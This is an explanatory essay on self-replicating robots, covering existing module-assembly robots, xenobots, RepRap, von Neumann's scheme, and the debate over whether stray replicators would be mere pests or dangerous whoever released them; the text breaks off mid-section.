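# Self-replicating robots: are they dangerous on their own, or mainly in human hands?

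## What a self-replicating robot is, and what has been built

A self-replicating robot is a physical machine that can make a working copy of itself, and that copy can do the same. Some engineers expect that such machines would be pests at worst if left alone, and that the serious danger is people who turn robots into weapons. Others think copying is dangerous no matter who starts it, and still others think copying is the wrong thing to worry about.

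They are all arguing about machines that mostly do not exist. This section begins with the few that do and how much help each needed to replicate.

### What counts as a copy

A replicator is anything that makes copies of itself, such as a bacterium, a rabbit, a computer worm (a program that spreads from one computer to another by itself) or a robot. How well it replicates depends on its environment. The roboticist Hod Lipson and the mathematician Bryant Adams illustrated this with rabbits, which replicate well in a forest, poorly in a desert and abysmally in deep space, according to Cornell University's *Researchers build a robot that can reproduce* (2005). Lipson concluded that self-replication is a matter of degree.

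Authors disagree about what counts as a self-replicating machine. Taylor and Dorin (2020), in *Self-Reproducing Machines*, the opening chapter of a history of the idea, reserve the term for a machine or factory that collects and processes its own raw materials before it builds its copy. Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a survey of the hardware, include any machine that builds its own structure from a stream of inputs, however well prepared those inputs are. They say a description of a replicator must specify its inputs, and they call leaving these out the "Fallacy of the Substrate".

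The term "self-replicating" can describe a robot that assembles copies of itself from identical modules that a person has laid out for it, or one that makes copies from raw materials such as rock and soil. People worry about the second kind.

Robotic self-copying can be divided into three grades. In module assembly, a robot snaps together a few ready-made units, each containing its own motors, magnets and electronics. In part-making, a machine makes some of its own components and people supply the rest. In raw-material copying, a machine or group of machines digs up or gathers its materials, makes every part and assembles the parts.

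### Von Neumann's scheme

In the late 1940s, before anyone had built a self-replicating machine, the mathematician John von Neumann wanted to know how one machine could build another at least as complicated as itself. The difficulty is that a machine that builds from a plan needs a plan of itself, and the plan is part of the machine. The plan therefore has to include a plan of the plan, which has to include another, and so on forever.

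His way out uses three units and a tape, as Taylor and Dorin explain in a later chapter, *From Idea to Reality*. The building unit reads a tape that describes some machine and builds that machine. The copying unit duplicates a tape without acting on anything written there. The control unit sets the other two to work. Call the three units together M, and write d(M) for the tape that describes them. Then:

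1. M receives the tape d(M).
2. The building unit reads the tape as instructions and builds a second M, which has no tape yet.
3. The copying unit duplicates d(M) without interpreting it.
4. The duplicate goes into the second M, which can now do the same again.

The regress does not arise, because d(M) describes only the three units. The tape needs no description because the copying unit copies it. If the tape describes M plus a drill, every descendant will have a drill. Descendants also inherit chance changes to the tape, so such machines could in principle evolve.

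Living cells use DNA in both ways, copying it and reading it to build proteins. Sipper and Reggia point out in *Go Forth and Replicate* (2001) that von Neumann drew this distinction several years before molecular biologists did.

Von Neumann's scheme solved the problem of instructions but set aside the physical problems of replication. He worked out the details only for an imaginary world, a flat grid of squares that change state by fixed rules. One machine with its tape would fill about 200,000 squares, and nobody had a computer that could run it until the 1990s. In that world, a machine creates new parts from nothing, needs no fuel and never wears out.

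### Closure

Engineers use the term "closure" for the share of its parts, materials, energy and instructions that a replicating system supplies for itself. A fully closed factory still takes in ore and sunlight, but it gets them on site, so nobody has to bring them.

Freitas and Merkle treat matter, energy and information separately. Information is the easy one, since computer viruses already contain all the instructions needed to copy themselves. Matter is harder. A 1980 NASA study of self-replicating lunar factories divided the problem into whether the system can make every part, enough of each, and fast enough. The designers kept having to revise the parts list, because making a missing part requires another machine, and the system may not be able to make all of that machine's parts.

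Several studies of manufacturing in space concluded that 90 to 96 per cent closure was within reach for particular products, none of them replicators. Engineers call the missing 4 to 10 per cent "vitamin parts", after the vitamin C that people have to eat because their bodies cannot make it. These parts are things like microchips, ball bearings and precision instruments. Closure of 96 per cent would cut rocket freight by a factor of 25, but it may be useless for a robot meant to multiply by itself, because a robot that cannot make chips cannot complete a copy of itself. Chips are the biggest problem among the vitamin parts. Freitas and Merkle estimate that a chip-making machine weighs about 35,000 times as much as the chips inside it.

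Taylor and Dorin, in *The Next Evolution*, distinguish two kinds of closure. A machine has production closure if it can make all of its components, and material closure if it can gather the raw materials for them from its surroundings. Most of the robots described below have neither.

### Robots that assemble copies from modules

*Self-reproducing machines* (Zykov, Mytilinaios, Adams and colleagues, 2005), published in Nature, describes the best-known example, which came from Lipson's laboratory at Cornell. The robot is a stack of four cubes, each about four inches on a side and split along a diagonal so that its halves can swivel. Each cube has electromagnets on its faces and a microprocessor containing the step-by-step instructions for replication (Live Science, *New Robots Clone Themselves*). To copy itself, the stack bends over and sets its top cube on the table, then adds fresh cubes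 from two feeding stations. A robot cannot reach over another of its own height, so the half-built copy has to help by standing itself up.

According to the paper's figure legend, reproduced in the blog post *Robotics* (2005), the whole process took about two and a half minutes. People kept restocking the feeding stations but did not otherwise intervene. The machine drew power through contacts in the table. It contained its own instructions, but its only physical contribution to the copy was stacking four identical objects.

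It also needed those objects in exactly the right place. Later in 2005 Saul Griffith and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) removed that requirement, and Soft Machines' *Self-replicating (macro-)bots* called the random supply of parts the important difference between the two designs. The MIT blocks drift on a shaking air table and latch together with small motorised hooks when they happen to collide. They come in yellow and green and form strings of five in a set order, such as yellow-green-green-yellow-yellow. A block lets go if the one next to it is the wrong colour, according to Live Science's *New 'Biological' Robots Build Themselves*. A correct string helps others like it to form, so correct strings multiply exponentially, according to Levine's *Machines making other machines* (2005). They can do so only while loose blocks remain, and the blocks cannot make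 hooks.

A more recent MIT project, published in 2022, has a practical aim. Amira Abdel-Rahman's robots look and move like large inchworms. They pick up small ready-made pieces, carry them and join them with magnets into a larger structure or another inchworm. A computer program controls the copying, with no person steering. It calculates how many robots a job needs and directs each one to keep building the structure, copy itself or make a bigger robot. But people have to manufacture the pieces beforehand. Because only people can make them, Lipson, interviewed for Science News Explores' *How to prevent the robot replication apocalypse*, does not consider runaway replication (copying that continues and spreads though no person wants it to) an issue for now.

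Lipson's current group at Columbia University has moved from robots that copy themselves to robots that grow. In *Robot Metabolism*, Wyder, Bakhda and colleagues (2024) built a motorised bar that extends from 28 to 43 centimetres and has magnetic connectors at its ends. A single bar can only crawl forwards and backwards. In the main experiment, six bars formed a triangle and a three-pointed star, which then merged. The combined robot crawled off a ledge and folded itself into a tetrahedron. The tetrahedron then picked up a seventh bar and used it as a walking stick, which made it about two-thirds faster down a slope.

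The bars look more independent on film than they were, because a person at a keyboard controlled them in every physical experiment. The first 37 attempts at the folding step went to learning the controls, moving the obstacle and flattening the carpet, and it took a few more before the step worked. No tetrahedron formed in 2,000 simulations that used random commands instead of an operator, though the team expects that longer runs would have produced one. Each bar carries its own batteries and costs more than $200 in materials.

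One of the Columbia experiments came close to copying. A finished tetrahedron stood over a slot, reached down with its spare bar and lifted a set of loose bars until they closed into a second tetrahedron, which crawled away. After the last change to the setup, this worked three times in ten. The robot was still only assembling modules, which people supplied.

### Xenobots

Some self-replicating machines are alive. Xenobots are small clusters of frog cells that researchers shape to perform tasks, and it is debatable whether they are robots or animals. Gershenson and Čejková (2021), in *Artificial life*, wrote that xenobots could not self-replicate, but that same year researchers reported xenobots that could.

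In *Kinematic self-replication in reconfigurable organisms*, Kriegman, Blackiston and colleagues (2021) took stem cells from early frog embryos and let them clump into balls of about 3,000 cells. These grew tiny beating hairs and could swim. The researchers put 12 of the balls into a dish with some 60,000 loose cells. As the balls swam, they pushed loose cells into heaps, and a heap of at least 50 cells could grow into a new swimming ball over five days. No offspring formed in dishes without parent balls, so the parents were building them.

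The line soon died out, even though the team moved each generation of offspring into a fresh dish with fresh cells. Copying stopped after one generation in four of the five trials and after two in the fifth. Each generation was smaller than the last, until the offspring were too small to swim. The team then used an evolutionary algorithm to search for better body shapes in simulation. It found a scoop-like C-shape, and when the researchers sculpted parents into that shape, copying continued for up to four generations.

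A frog cell is a far more capable module than a magnetic cube, since it sticks to its neighbours and turns into skin without instruction from the parent. But the xenobots cannot make frog cells. Like the cubes and the inchworms, they assemble units that came from somewhere else. They also do not feed, so they live on the energy that the egg supplied and fall apart after 10 to 14 days.

### RepRap and part-making

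Adrian Bowyer, an engineer at the University of Bath, argued that most of the difficulty comes from asking one machine both to make its parts and to assemble them. In *The Self-replicating Rapid Prototyper*, Bowyer (2006) proposed the RepRap, a 3D printer that prints components for another RepRap and leaves the assembly to people. He compared this arrangement to flowers and insects. The printer also makes combs, coat hooks and other useful things, which encourage people to build more printers, much as nectar encourages insects to pollinate flowers.

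The machine melts plastic and squeezes it through a nozzle about half a millimetre wide. Printed corner pieces hold together a frame of steel rods. The moving platform is made of four identical sections, because a printer cannot print anything larger than its own working space. People buy the rods, screws, electric motors and chips. Bowyer did not consider this cheating, since humans cannot reproduce without a supply of amino acids either. He expected the list of bought parts to shrink as users improved the design.

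The RepRaps that people went on to build print about half of their own components, by the usual estimate. That estimate counts pieces, and it overstates how much of itself the machine can make, because the pieces it prints are the plastic ones. *More Recent Developments*, Taylor and Dorin's 2020 survey of the field, reported that 3D printing alone could not yet produce a complete robot with its electronics, motors and power source.

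### Robots in robot factories

Gershenson and Čejková also wrote that factories where robots construct other robots had never existed outside fiction. This is too strong if it includes factories where robots only work on the assembly line. Wyder and colleagues acknowledge, in distinguishing their own work from ordinary manufacturing, that robots help make robots in various ways, and the Japanese company Fanuc has for years used its robot arms to assemble more robot arms. The claim is about right for factories run entirely by robots, because people design the arms, order the chips and bearings, repair the line and decide how many arms to build. An arm that bolts together another arm from delivered parts is assembling modules, as the Cornell cubes did, but with much better modules.

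A larger unit can come closer to self-replication. Ford's River Rouge complex near Detroit, begun in 1918, took in iron ore, coal and rubber from Ford's own mines, fields and plantations and sent out finished cars. Freitas and Merkle credit it with nearly complete closure in making automobiles, but the cars it made could not build another plant. Their example of a system that does reproduce itself is all American factories taken together, which can make more factories. They count such a system as self-replicating whether or not people control it. That is a reasonable definition, but the example is a weak precedent for machines multiplying without people, because people work throughout the American economy.

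### Where things stand

Robots that copy themselves from raw material exist only as designs. Freitas (1981) designed a lunar factory that would grow from a 100-ton "seed", following the previous year's NASA study, but NASA did not pursue the idea. Later designers have tried to use fewer types of part, and one group proposed building everything from 13 basic types. The engineer Alex Ellery wants to make replicators entirely from lunar materials. He has concentrated on 3D-printing electric motors, which he sees as a key hurdle, and has found no fundamental obstacle. Taylor and Dorin found none in theory either, but in 2020 they still called a manufacturing machine with full material closure "a distant dream".

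Several laboratories have demonstrated module assembly, in quite different materials. Part-making has been achieved for about half of a printer, with a person assembling the parts. No one has built a robot that makes all of its own parts, let alone one that also finds the material for them. The most alarming scenarios require raw-material copying, including "grey goo", in which microscopic replicators turn living matter into copies of themselves.

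## The case that stray robots would be pests and people the real threat

Some engineers expect that self-replicating robots would be merely pests if someone eventually built them to copy themselves from raw materials and a few got loose. The robots would turn up in scrapyards and tap into power lines, people would complain, and someone would get rid of them. On this view, the real danger is robots that people arm and send out.

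The argument has four steps:

1. A self-replicating robot has to spend energy and material on copying. Anything it spends on weapons or fighting leaves less for copies.
2. If the copies vary, the designs that leave the most copies will become common. Finding power and material helps a robot to leave copies, and so does avoiding removal. Attacking people helps with neither.
3. Stray robots would therefore most likely be a nuisance. They would take electricity or scrap, and people could trap them, starve them of supplies or smash them, much as people deal with mosquitoes.
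4. A person who wants to do harm can choose a target, plan an attack and change the plan if it fails. A stray robot does none of this, so the serious danger comes from people who use robots as weapons.

### Which steps have evidence behind them

The first step is mostly physics, since copying takes energy and material and a robot has a limited supply of both. Some evidence from simulations also suggests that replicators lose whatever slows their copying. *Nothing in evolution makes sense except in the light of parasitism* (Hickinbotham, Stepney and Hogeweg, 2021) started with a hand-designed program that copied other programs and occasionally made a mistake. Shorter programs appeared almost immediately and had an advantage because they took less time to copy, and the original type became shorter too. Like the longer programs, a robot that carried a weapon it never used would be at a disadvantage.

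But a weapon can still be worth the resources it uses. Wasps use energy to make venom, and they do well enough. The argument therefore needs its second step to explain why a weapon would not help a stray robot enough to justify those resources.

Part of that step is well established. *The Selfish Machine?*, a philosophical paper by Boudry and Friederich on whether AI systems will evolve to be selfish, lists three conditions for natural selection, taken from the biologist Richard Lewontin: individuals have to differ, the differences have to affect how well they survive and reproduce, and their offspring have to inherit those differences. Bowyer, the designer of the RepRap printer, therefore went slightly too far when he said in his 2006 paper that anything able to copy itself "immediately and inescapably becomes subject to Darwinian selection". Most computer viruses multiply without any source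 of mutation, so they do not evolve in the usual sense. A robot that copied itself perfectly would not evolve either, and its copies would go on doing whatever its builders designed it to do.

The rest of the step, that attacking people never helps a robot leave copies, is an assumption. It seems reasonable as long as nobody is trying to get rid of the robots. But the argument also includes the claim that people would trap and smash them, and a robot that could break traps or drive people off might then leave more copies than one that could not. Maarten Boudry makes a related point about pests in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), arguing that the replicators best at evading destruction go on to reproduce, so efforts to remove them produce hardier nuisances. He notes that after centuries of trying, people have eradicated only one infectious disease, smallpox.

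Hiding usually takes fewer resources than fighting, and most household pests hide. Selection would probably produce robots that are hard to find before robots that attack. Robots that hide would still be a nuisance, but harder to trap.

Robots could also hurt people without being hostile or benefiting from the harm. In *Robot Evolution*, Eiben, Ellers and colleagues (2021) consider robots that evolve to do a job that people have set. Such robots might take houses apart for the stones or cut up car tyres for the rubber, and in the extreme case they might injure someone who was in the way.

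Nobody can test the third step directly, because no such robots exist. The claim that people could cut off their supplies holds for everything built so far. Douglas Blackiston, one of the makers of the frog-cell xenobots, said in Nautilus' *The Uncanny Valley of Xenobots* that they could not spread in the wild because a pond would have to contain "an impossible amount of frog stem cells". He contrasted them with invasive species and genetically modified organisms, which have spread. Robots that depend on factory-made parts have the same weakness as xenobots, but the argument is about robots that copy themselves from raw materials, which would not.

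Whether trapping would work depends on the doubling time, which is how long a population of replicators takes to double. To stop the population growing, people have to destroy half of the robots in every doubling time. That is easy if the robots take a year to double and close to hopeless if they take a day. Bowyer gave the example of printers that each make one copy of themselves and one plastic comb a day. After 18 days there would be about 262,000 printers, together making more combs than an industrial moulding machine that turns out 10,000 an hour. After a month or so there would be one printer for every person on Earth. Bowyer added that the printers would run out of resources well before then, and he was assuming that people would make room for them in their homes. Every real pest runs into limits of this kind, but it matters how much the population has used up by the time it reaches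 them.

The fourth step has the most evidence. People have already put weapons on flying drones and ground robots. *Killer military robots pose latest threat to humanity* (2008) describes a speech that year in which the roboticist Noel Sharkey of the University of Sheffield warned of an international robot arms race and said it might not be long before terrorists replaced suicide bombers with robots. The computer scientist Yampolskiy (2021), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, considers deliberate design the strongest argument against people who dismiss the risks of AI. It is hard to see what would stop someone from building a dangerous system on purpose, whereas one can argue that a particular accident will not happen or that engineers will prevent it. A later survey of the same debate, *AI Risk Skepticism* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023), also warns that some machines would be disastrous in the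 wrong hands.

The weak point is the comparison of a person who has a plan with a robot that has none, because it leaves out the person who plans to release replicators. That person would choose the target, and the copying would multiply the weapons. The fourth step gives good reason to fear people with armed robots, but no evidence about how dangerous a stray replicator would be.

### Where the mosquito comparison comes from

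It is not clear who first compared stray robots to mosquitoes. Bowyer is an obvious candidate because he builds machines that make their own parts and explains them with biology, but he usually compares them to useful organisms. His 2006 paper compares improving the RepRap to breeding cows from wild aurochs and wheat from wild grass. In a 2007 talk, which Zuckerman wrote up in *Pop!Tech*, Bowyer used the example of chickens, which "can't run, can't fly and taste good". Despite these traits, there are about 15 billion chickens because people help them reproduce.

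Bowyer holds a view that would support the pest argument. In an interview with 3DSourced, he said he had never been very interested in a fully self-replicating machine, because evolution has almost entirely abandoned the idea. Organisms depend on other organisms to reproduce, and he saw no reason for the RepRap to be different. If he is right, a stray robot would always need something that people could take away. He may have said more about stray machines elsewhere, since a reader's comment under Techdirt's *Self Replicating Machine Guru Interview* (2005) mentions that he answered a question about grey goo in an interview around that time.

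Other people have made similar comparisons. Computer scientists who met at Asilomar in California to discuss the future of AI suggested that worms and viruses that defy extermination had reached a "cockroach" stage of machine intelligence. The MIT Press Reader's *When DIY Robots Invade* uses "robot smog" to describe a future in which millions of home-made robots clutter public places, a kind of pollution that makes life worse for everyone. Robot smog is close to the third step because it is a large-scale nuisance without malice, but people build every one of those robots. The full argument, including the comparison to mosquitoes, is best treated as having no known author.

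### Drexler's change of emphasis

K. Eric Drexler, who introduced the term "nanotechnology" to describe machines that build products atom by atom, is the best-known engineer to have said that people are the main danger. His 1986 book *Engines of Creation* had warned of runaway replicators, the scenario that became known as grey goo. In June 2004 he and Chris Phoenix published the paper *Safe Exponential Manufacturing*, which the Institute of Physics announced in a press release headed *Nanotechnology pioneer slays 'grey goo' myths* (2004).

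Newspapers reported this position confusingly. One reported Drexler as saying that there was nothing to fear from nanotechnology and, two sentences later, that people might use it to make powerful weapons. So a week after the press release, Drexler set out the position himself in *You have been 'grey gooed'* (2004). He wrote that runaway replication is "not forbidden by physical law", but that it had drawn attention away from more pressing problems. He saw the chief danger as what people choose to do with powerful technologies in a world of economic and strategic competition, not what nanomachines might do by accident.

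Drexler reached the same conclusion as the pest argument, but because he thought nobody would have a reason to build a loose replicator, not because he thought one would be mild. A desktop factory with very small working parts would be simpler and more efficient than a swarm of tiny robots, and about as mobile as a printer. Designers had begun dropping small self-replicating systems from their plans more than ten years earlier. A runaway replicator would take a lot of difficult engineering, and a manufacturer would gain nothing from it.

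A manufacturer would not build a dangerous self-replicator, but somebody who wanted a weapon might. Drexler seems to have recognised this, because he said that with hindsight he would have given the scenario a duller name, such as "deliberately engineered dangerous self-replication". He counted both the intended and unintended consequences of people's choices as part of the chief danger, whereas the fourth step covers only people who want to do harm. His description would include a company that released a badly designed replicator to beat a competitor, even though its robots would be strays.

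Phoenix and Drexler had another argument that is closer to the pest view. As University of Toronto Magazine explained it, using the example of a dandelion and a lion, the chemicals in nature are too varied for a replicator to feed on everything. This is a good argument against a machine that eats the whole living world, but it is less reassuring about smaller disasters, because real pests are selective too, and a caterpillar that can live on only one kind of plant can still ruin a field of it.

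### Living with replicators

Freitas and Merkle write that "replication is nothing new". People have always lived among things that copy themselves, from horses and birds to bacteria and viruses, and have put many of them to work. Farming, brewing and cheesemaking all depend on replicators, and the drug company Eli Lilly has used engineered bacteria to make human insulin since 1982. They conclude that people have managed the risks successfully and that there is "every reason to expect this success to continue".

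People's record with replicators is real but mixed. Freitas and Merkle include viruses in their list of familiar replicators, so the success they describe includes every epidemic that people have lived through. People also had immune systems that evolved alongside germs, and they have no similar defence against robots. Freitas and Merkle answer that every defence against harmful organisms has a mechanical counterpart, which should work at least as well. That may be so, but no one has built those defences or had anything to test them on.

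Besides relying on history, Freitas and Merkle want every artificial replicator to be "inherently safe", meaning that it cannot evolve and does not compete with living things for resources. They recommend two methods in particular. In a "broadcast architecture", the robot receives its instructions from a transmitter instead of storing them, so people can stop the copying by switching the transmitter off. In a "vitamin architecture", the robot needs an ingredient that does not occur in nature, so it can copy itself only where people supply that ingredient.

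They would make any other kind of self-replicating machine illegal, nationally and internationally. Both men also helped to draft guidelines for the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organisation that Drexler founded. One principle in the guidelines is that artificial replicators must not be able to replicate in a natural, uncontrolled environment. The suggested safeguards include encrypted blueprints, which a copying error would turn into nonsense, and dates after which a device stops working.

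It would be strange to ask for a worldwide ban if stray replicators were no worse than mosquitoes. Freitas and Merkle are confident about replicators that cannot live in the wild, while the pest argument is about replicators that can. Freitas and Merkle do agree with the pest argument on who would be to blame, since they expect any unsafe machines to come from individual lawbreakers or rogue states.

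They also quote the physicist Freeman Dyson, who predicted in 1972 that self-reproducing machines would one day build cities and raise chickens. Dyson expected the machines to stay under human control, but he thought that, used unwisely, they offered "a rapid road to ecological disaster". He worried that people could cause such harm through poor judgement, even without malice.

### Robots that people breed

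Some researchers who evolve robots have defended them in public. In 2015 the Cambridge roboticist Fumiya Iida, in *Is it dangerous to have robots evolving by themselves?*, described a "mother" robot his group had built. It assembled "children" from one to five plastic cubes with a small motor inside, tested how well each one crawled, and used the best designs as the starting point for the next generation. By the end, the best children, which no person had designed, completed the crawling task twice as quickly as the best of the first generation.

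Iida answers no to the question in his title. He argues that engineers build technology piece by piece and come to understand why each piece works, so evolving robots will always stay "within our expected boundaries and control". This was plainly true of his own robots. The children were crawling plastic cubes that posed little threat and were too simple to become mothers. But Iida also wrote that there was no reason why robots could not become mothers as the technology advanced. And he valued the mother robot because it found designs that engineers would have been unlikely to consider, which makes it hard to be sure that engineers will always understand such a machine.

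Alan Winfield, a roboticist in Bristol, is more guarded in Digital Trends' *Evolving, self-replicating robots are here* (2021). His project uses a small automated factory that prints a robot's skeleton and then adds wheels, sensors and motors from a stock of ready-made parts. Winfield said that if such a factory went to another planet, the robots "cannot run away", because the parts would run out and the factory would eventually fail. This protection lasts only until robots can gather materials and print those parts themselves. Winfield also prefers to keep reproduction in one central machine, because people can shut it down. He said that creating self-sufficient replicators by accident "would be a very bad idea".

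Both men are confident because people control how the robots reproduce, not because they think stray robots would be harmless. Boudry and Friederich make the same distinction using domestic animals. Breeders can choose the docile animals in every generation, and people can do the same with machines as long as they choose which ones get copied. Competition among machines will then not necessarily produce aggressive ones. But Boudry and Friederich accept that superintelligent machines could be a grave danger to human societies if they went "feral" and reproduced without supervision. The pest argument is about feral robots, so the good behaviour of robots that people breed does not support it.

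### The premises that replicators stay simple and pests do little harm

The pest argument depends most on two premises, that the replicators stay simple and that pests do little harm.

The first has some support in the laboratory. Xenobots shrank from one generation to the next until they could no longer swim, and the robots people have built so far copy themselves exactly or not at all. Simulated replicators have behaved differently. In the simulations of Hickinbotham and colleagues, the short programs were parasites that relied on other programs to copy them. The other programs responded by evolving a way to slow copying, which reduced the parasites' advantage. Something similar happened in Tierra, the ecologist Tom Ray's virtual world, where programs competed for memory and processor time. *Fundamental constraints to the logic of living systems* describes how short, fast-copying programs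 were followed by parasites, then by parasites of the parasites and defences against them, and eventually by programs that cooperated.

These are programs in worlds whose designers built in mutations. A robot that takes weeks to copy itself would evolve far more slowly, and people would have time to notice. But Tierra shows that simple replicators can become complicated without anyone designing them to, when their main problem is other replicators.

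A stray robot might not be simple to begin with, either. If its builders had given it a capable AI system so that it could find ore and repair itself, it would still have that system after it escaped, without needing to evolve it. The comparison with an insect may be fair for a robot that only copies itself, but people will probably want their robots to do other things.

Simplicity probably would not make the robots safe either. Eiben and colleagues argue that physical robots could do serious harm with only the intelligence of an animal. Ants and wasps are not clever individually, but they achieve a lot by working together in large numbers. The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels similarly argue that AI systems that can evolve could become dangerous long before they match human intelligence. *Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) adds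 that even breeding under human control can go wrong. People can only judge a complex system by how it behaves in tests, which may miss a rare but catastrophic failure.

The premise that pests do little harm is the weaker of the two. Even people who are fairly relaxed about AI do not always go that far. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy's survey includes the argument that AI systems will probably fail in ways short of human extinction before they fail in ways that cause it, and that people will learn from the earlier failures. This still allows for very serious failures, including most kinds of disaster, so it is much less comforting than the claim that stray machines would be a nuisance.

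Mosquitoes are pests too, and they kill very large numbers of people every year by spreading malaria and other diseases, without intending any harm. People have also caused a lot of damage by moving ordinary animals and plants to new places. The Conversation's *Will self-replicating xenobots cure diseases, yield new bioweapons* (2021) cites that history as a reason for care with xenobots, since introduced organisms can accidentally do severe damage to an ecosystem. Eiben and colleagues compared robots that multiply out of control to a plague of locusts, which don't attack people but can strip the crops from a huge area and leave the people there to starve.

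## The case that copying is dangerous whoever starts it

The opposing view is that a machine's ability to copy itself makes it dangerous. A replicator released as a weapon and one lost through carelessness could have much the same results after enough rounds of copying. People who hold this view mostly agree that people who use replicators as weapons are a threat, but they reject the idea that a stray machine would only be a nuisance.

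### Butler and Dyson

In June 1863, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed "Darwin Among the Machines", a letter by Samuel Butler, later a well-known English novelist. Butler expected machines to overtake people, as Taylor and Dorin recount in *Past Visions of Artificial Futures* (2018). He thought machines would probably treat people kindly, because they would still need people to feed them, repair them and build their offspring. Then he imagined machines that could reproduce for themselves. In the letter, reproduced in Pessimists Archive's *A Warning About AI from 1863 (!)*, he called for "war to the death" and the destruction of every machine.

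In his 1872 novel *Erewhon*, Butler described a less violent route to the same end. People work hard to make machines "breed better and better" because they believe it is in their interest, and humanity degenerates as machines do more and more for it.

Dyson's warning about ecological disaster comes from his 1972 lecture, *The World, The Flesh, and the Devil*. He imagined a single "egg machine" whose descendants would grow into an industrial complex of any size. He thought people might strictly limit such machines on Earth. The machines could multiply in the oceans and collect minerals, for instance, but people might prefer that corals and oysters do the job more quietly.

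### Drexler's plants and bacteria

Drexler's *Engines of Creation* (1986) turned this general unease into a specific scenario. He proposed "assemblers", robots the size of bacteria that would join molecules to build products, and could also build more assemblers. An assembler might go on copying itself in the wild if it carried its own instructions, could move around and could use living matter as raw material, and if nobody had built in a limit.

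Drexler gave two examples, which Freitas and Merkle quote. Artificial plants with leaves no more efficient than the solar cells of the time could out-compete real plants and fill the biosphere with inedible foliage. Tough artificial bacteria that could eat almost anything could spread like pollen and reduce the biosphere to dust in days. He added that people already had enough trouble controlling viruses and fruit flies.

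Drexler's bacteria became famous as grey goo, but his plants are arguably the better example. Solar cells already convert a larger share of sunlight into usable energy than most leaves do, so he was not assuming any great advance in efficiency. The hard part is that his plants would have to build themselves out of soil and air, which no solar panel does. If they could, they would be able to displace real plants just by taking their light, without attacking or eating anything.

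Drexler wrote that a replicator able to wipe out life might be "less inspiring than a single species of crabgrass". In *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy* (2000), Freitas suggested a more exact name for this threat, global ecophagy, and worked out physical limits on the process. *Observational Signatures of Self-Destructive Civilisations* (2015) lists the four kinds he distinguished by habitat: grey goo on land, grey plankton in the sea, grey dust in the air, and grey lichen, which would draw its energy from minerals.

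In May 2003 the United States House of Representatives passed a nanotechnology bill that called for a safety study covering self-replicating machines and their release into natural environments. According to Freitas and Merkle, the version that became law called for only a study of whether "molecular self-assembly" was feasible.

### Joy's bomb and bot

Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, made the best-known statement of the whole case in *Why the future doesn't need us*, an essay for Wired (Joy, 2000). He argued that robots, engineered organisms and microscopic robots share a danger that earlier weapons lacked, because they can copy themselves. "A bomb is blown up only once", he wrote, but one robot can become many. Joy had spent much of his career working on computer networks, and he thought runaway copying there was a nuisance that could at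 worst take down a machine or a network. He expected runaway copying in the physical world to do far more damage.

Joy worried about misuse at least as much as about machines that escape, though people sometimes remember the essay as a warning about escape. He usually mentioned the two together, as when he wrote that the new technologies could produce "whole new classes of accidents and abuses". He feared that genetic engineering would give people the power to create a plague, "whether militarily, accidentally, or in a deliberate terrorist act". He pointed out that an attacker using nanotechnology would not have to be suicidal, because they could build a device that affected only one region or group of people. He also warned that grey goo could come from "a simple laboratory accident".

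Joy thought that replication makes both misuse and accidents worse. Nuclear weapons had required rare materials and closely guarded information, but he thought that knowledge alone would be enough for the new technologies. A small group could then do, deliberately or through carelessness, what only a state could do before. Philip K. Dick had already combined misuse and accident in his 1953 story *Second Variety*. In Taylor and Dorin's summary, one side in a long war designs killer robots that can manufacture themselves. The robots become too dangerous for their designers to go near, so people leave them to reproduce alone, and the robots start designing new kinds.

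The laboratory accident is the weakest part of Joy's case, at least for grey goo. Freitas and Merkle quote a list from the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, a research group, of five things a speck of goo would have to do: move through the environment, protect itself with a shell, carry a full set of blueprints and the computers to read them, break down whatever chemicals it met, and build new machinery from the results. Nobody is likely to put all of that into one speck by mistake. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Future of Atomically Precise Manufacturing* (2024) calls the chance of designing such a thing by accident vanishingly small, and infers that grey goo would have to be designed maliciously.

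That inference goes too far. Designing a replicator by accident is different from designing one on purpose and then losing control of it. The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology itself worries about irresponsible hobbyists, and compares them to "script kiddies", people who release computer viruses written by others, often with little idea of how the code works. A script kiddie may want to cause mischief but not a catastrophe. A military laboratory could also lose control of a weapon it never meant to use.

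The reassurance is weaker still for larger robots. Some engineers want robots that dig up their own materials and copy themselves, for mining or for building on the Moon, and they would deliberately give those robots most of the dangerous abilities. Nanotechnologists, by contrast, can say that nobody has a good reason to build a free-living assembler, because a desktop factory would do the job better.

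There are five reasons to treat replication as a danger in itself, and defenders of the pest view address each one.

### The size of the first release does not limit the harm

The size of the first release matters surprisingly little with a replicator, unlike the size of a bomb. If a population starts with *N* machines and doubles every *T* days, it will contain *N* × 2^(*t*/*T*) machines after *t* days. Starting with one machine instead of a thousand delays the population's growth by about ten doubling times, because ten doublings multiply a population by 1,024.

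If the robots double daily, a single escaped robot is only ten days behind a deliberate attack with a thousand. This is the best reason to say that it does not matter who starts the copying. If the robots double once a year, though, the escaped robot is ten years behind, and people have a decade to notice it.

The usual answer is that exponential growth never lasts. Project Syndicate's *It's a Smaller World* compares assemblers with bacteria, which cannot travel far unless something carries them and soon run out of raw material. This is a good reason to doubt that anything would consume the whole planet. But a population may still strip a smaller area before it stops growing, and bacteria are often carried to new places.

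A defender can also object that Joy's comparison with bombs is unfair, because people can always build another bomb. Chris Phoenix, Drexler's co-author, thought that factories turning out ordinary weapons "in unprecedented quantity" would be a far more serious problem than runaway replication, according to *Nanotechnology pioneer slays 'grey goo' myths*. He may well have been right that the factories were more likely. But a weapons factory stops when its owners run out of money or change their minds, while a replicator in the wild has no owner.

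### Nobody can deter a replicator or bargain with it

Governments threaten to retaliate against attackers, and police arrest people, but neither works on a machine that has nothing to lose and can't be bargained with. The person who released it may be unable to stop it. According to the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, grey goo would be almost useless to an army or a business but might suit a blackmailer. Even a blackmailer would have leverage only until the release, because victims would have no reason to pay afterwards.

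In another of Dick's stories, "Autofac" (1955), a network of automatic factories keeps producing goods after a war. The survivors are ready to take over production again, but they have no way to signal this to the factories.

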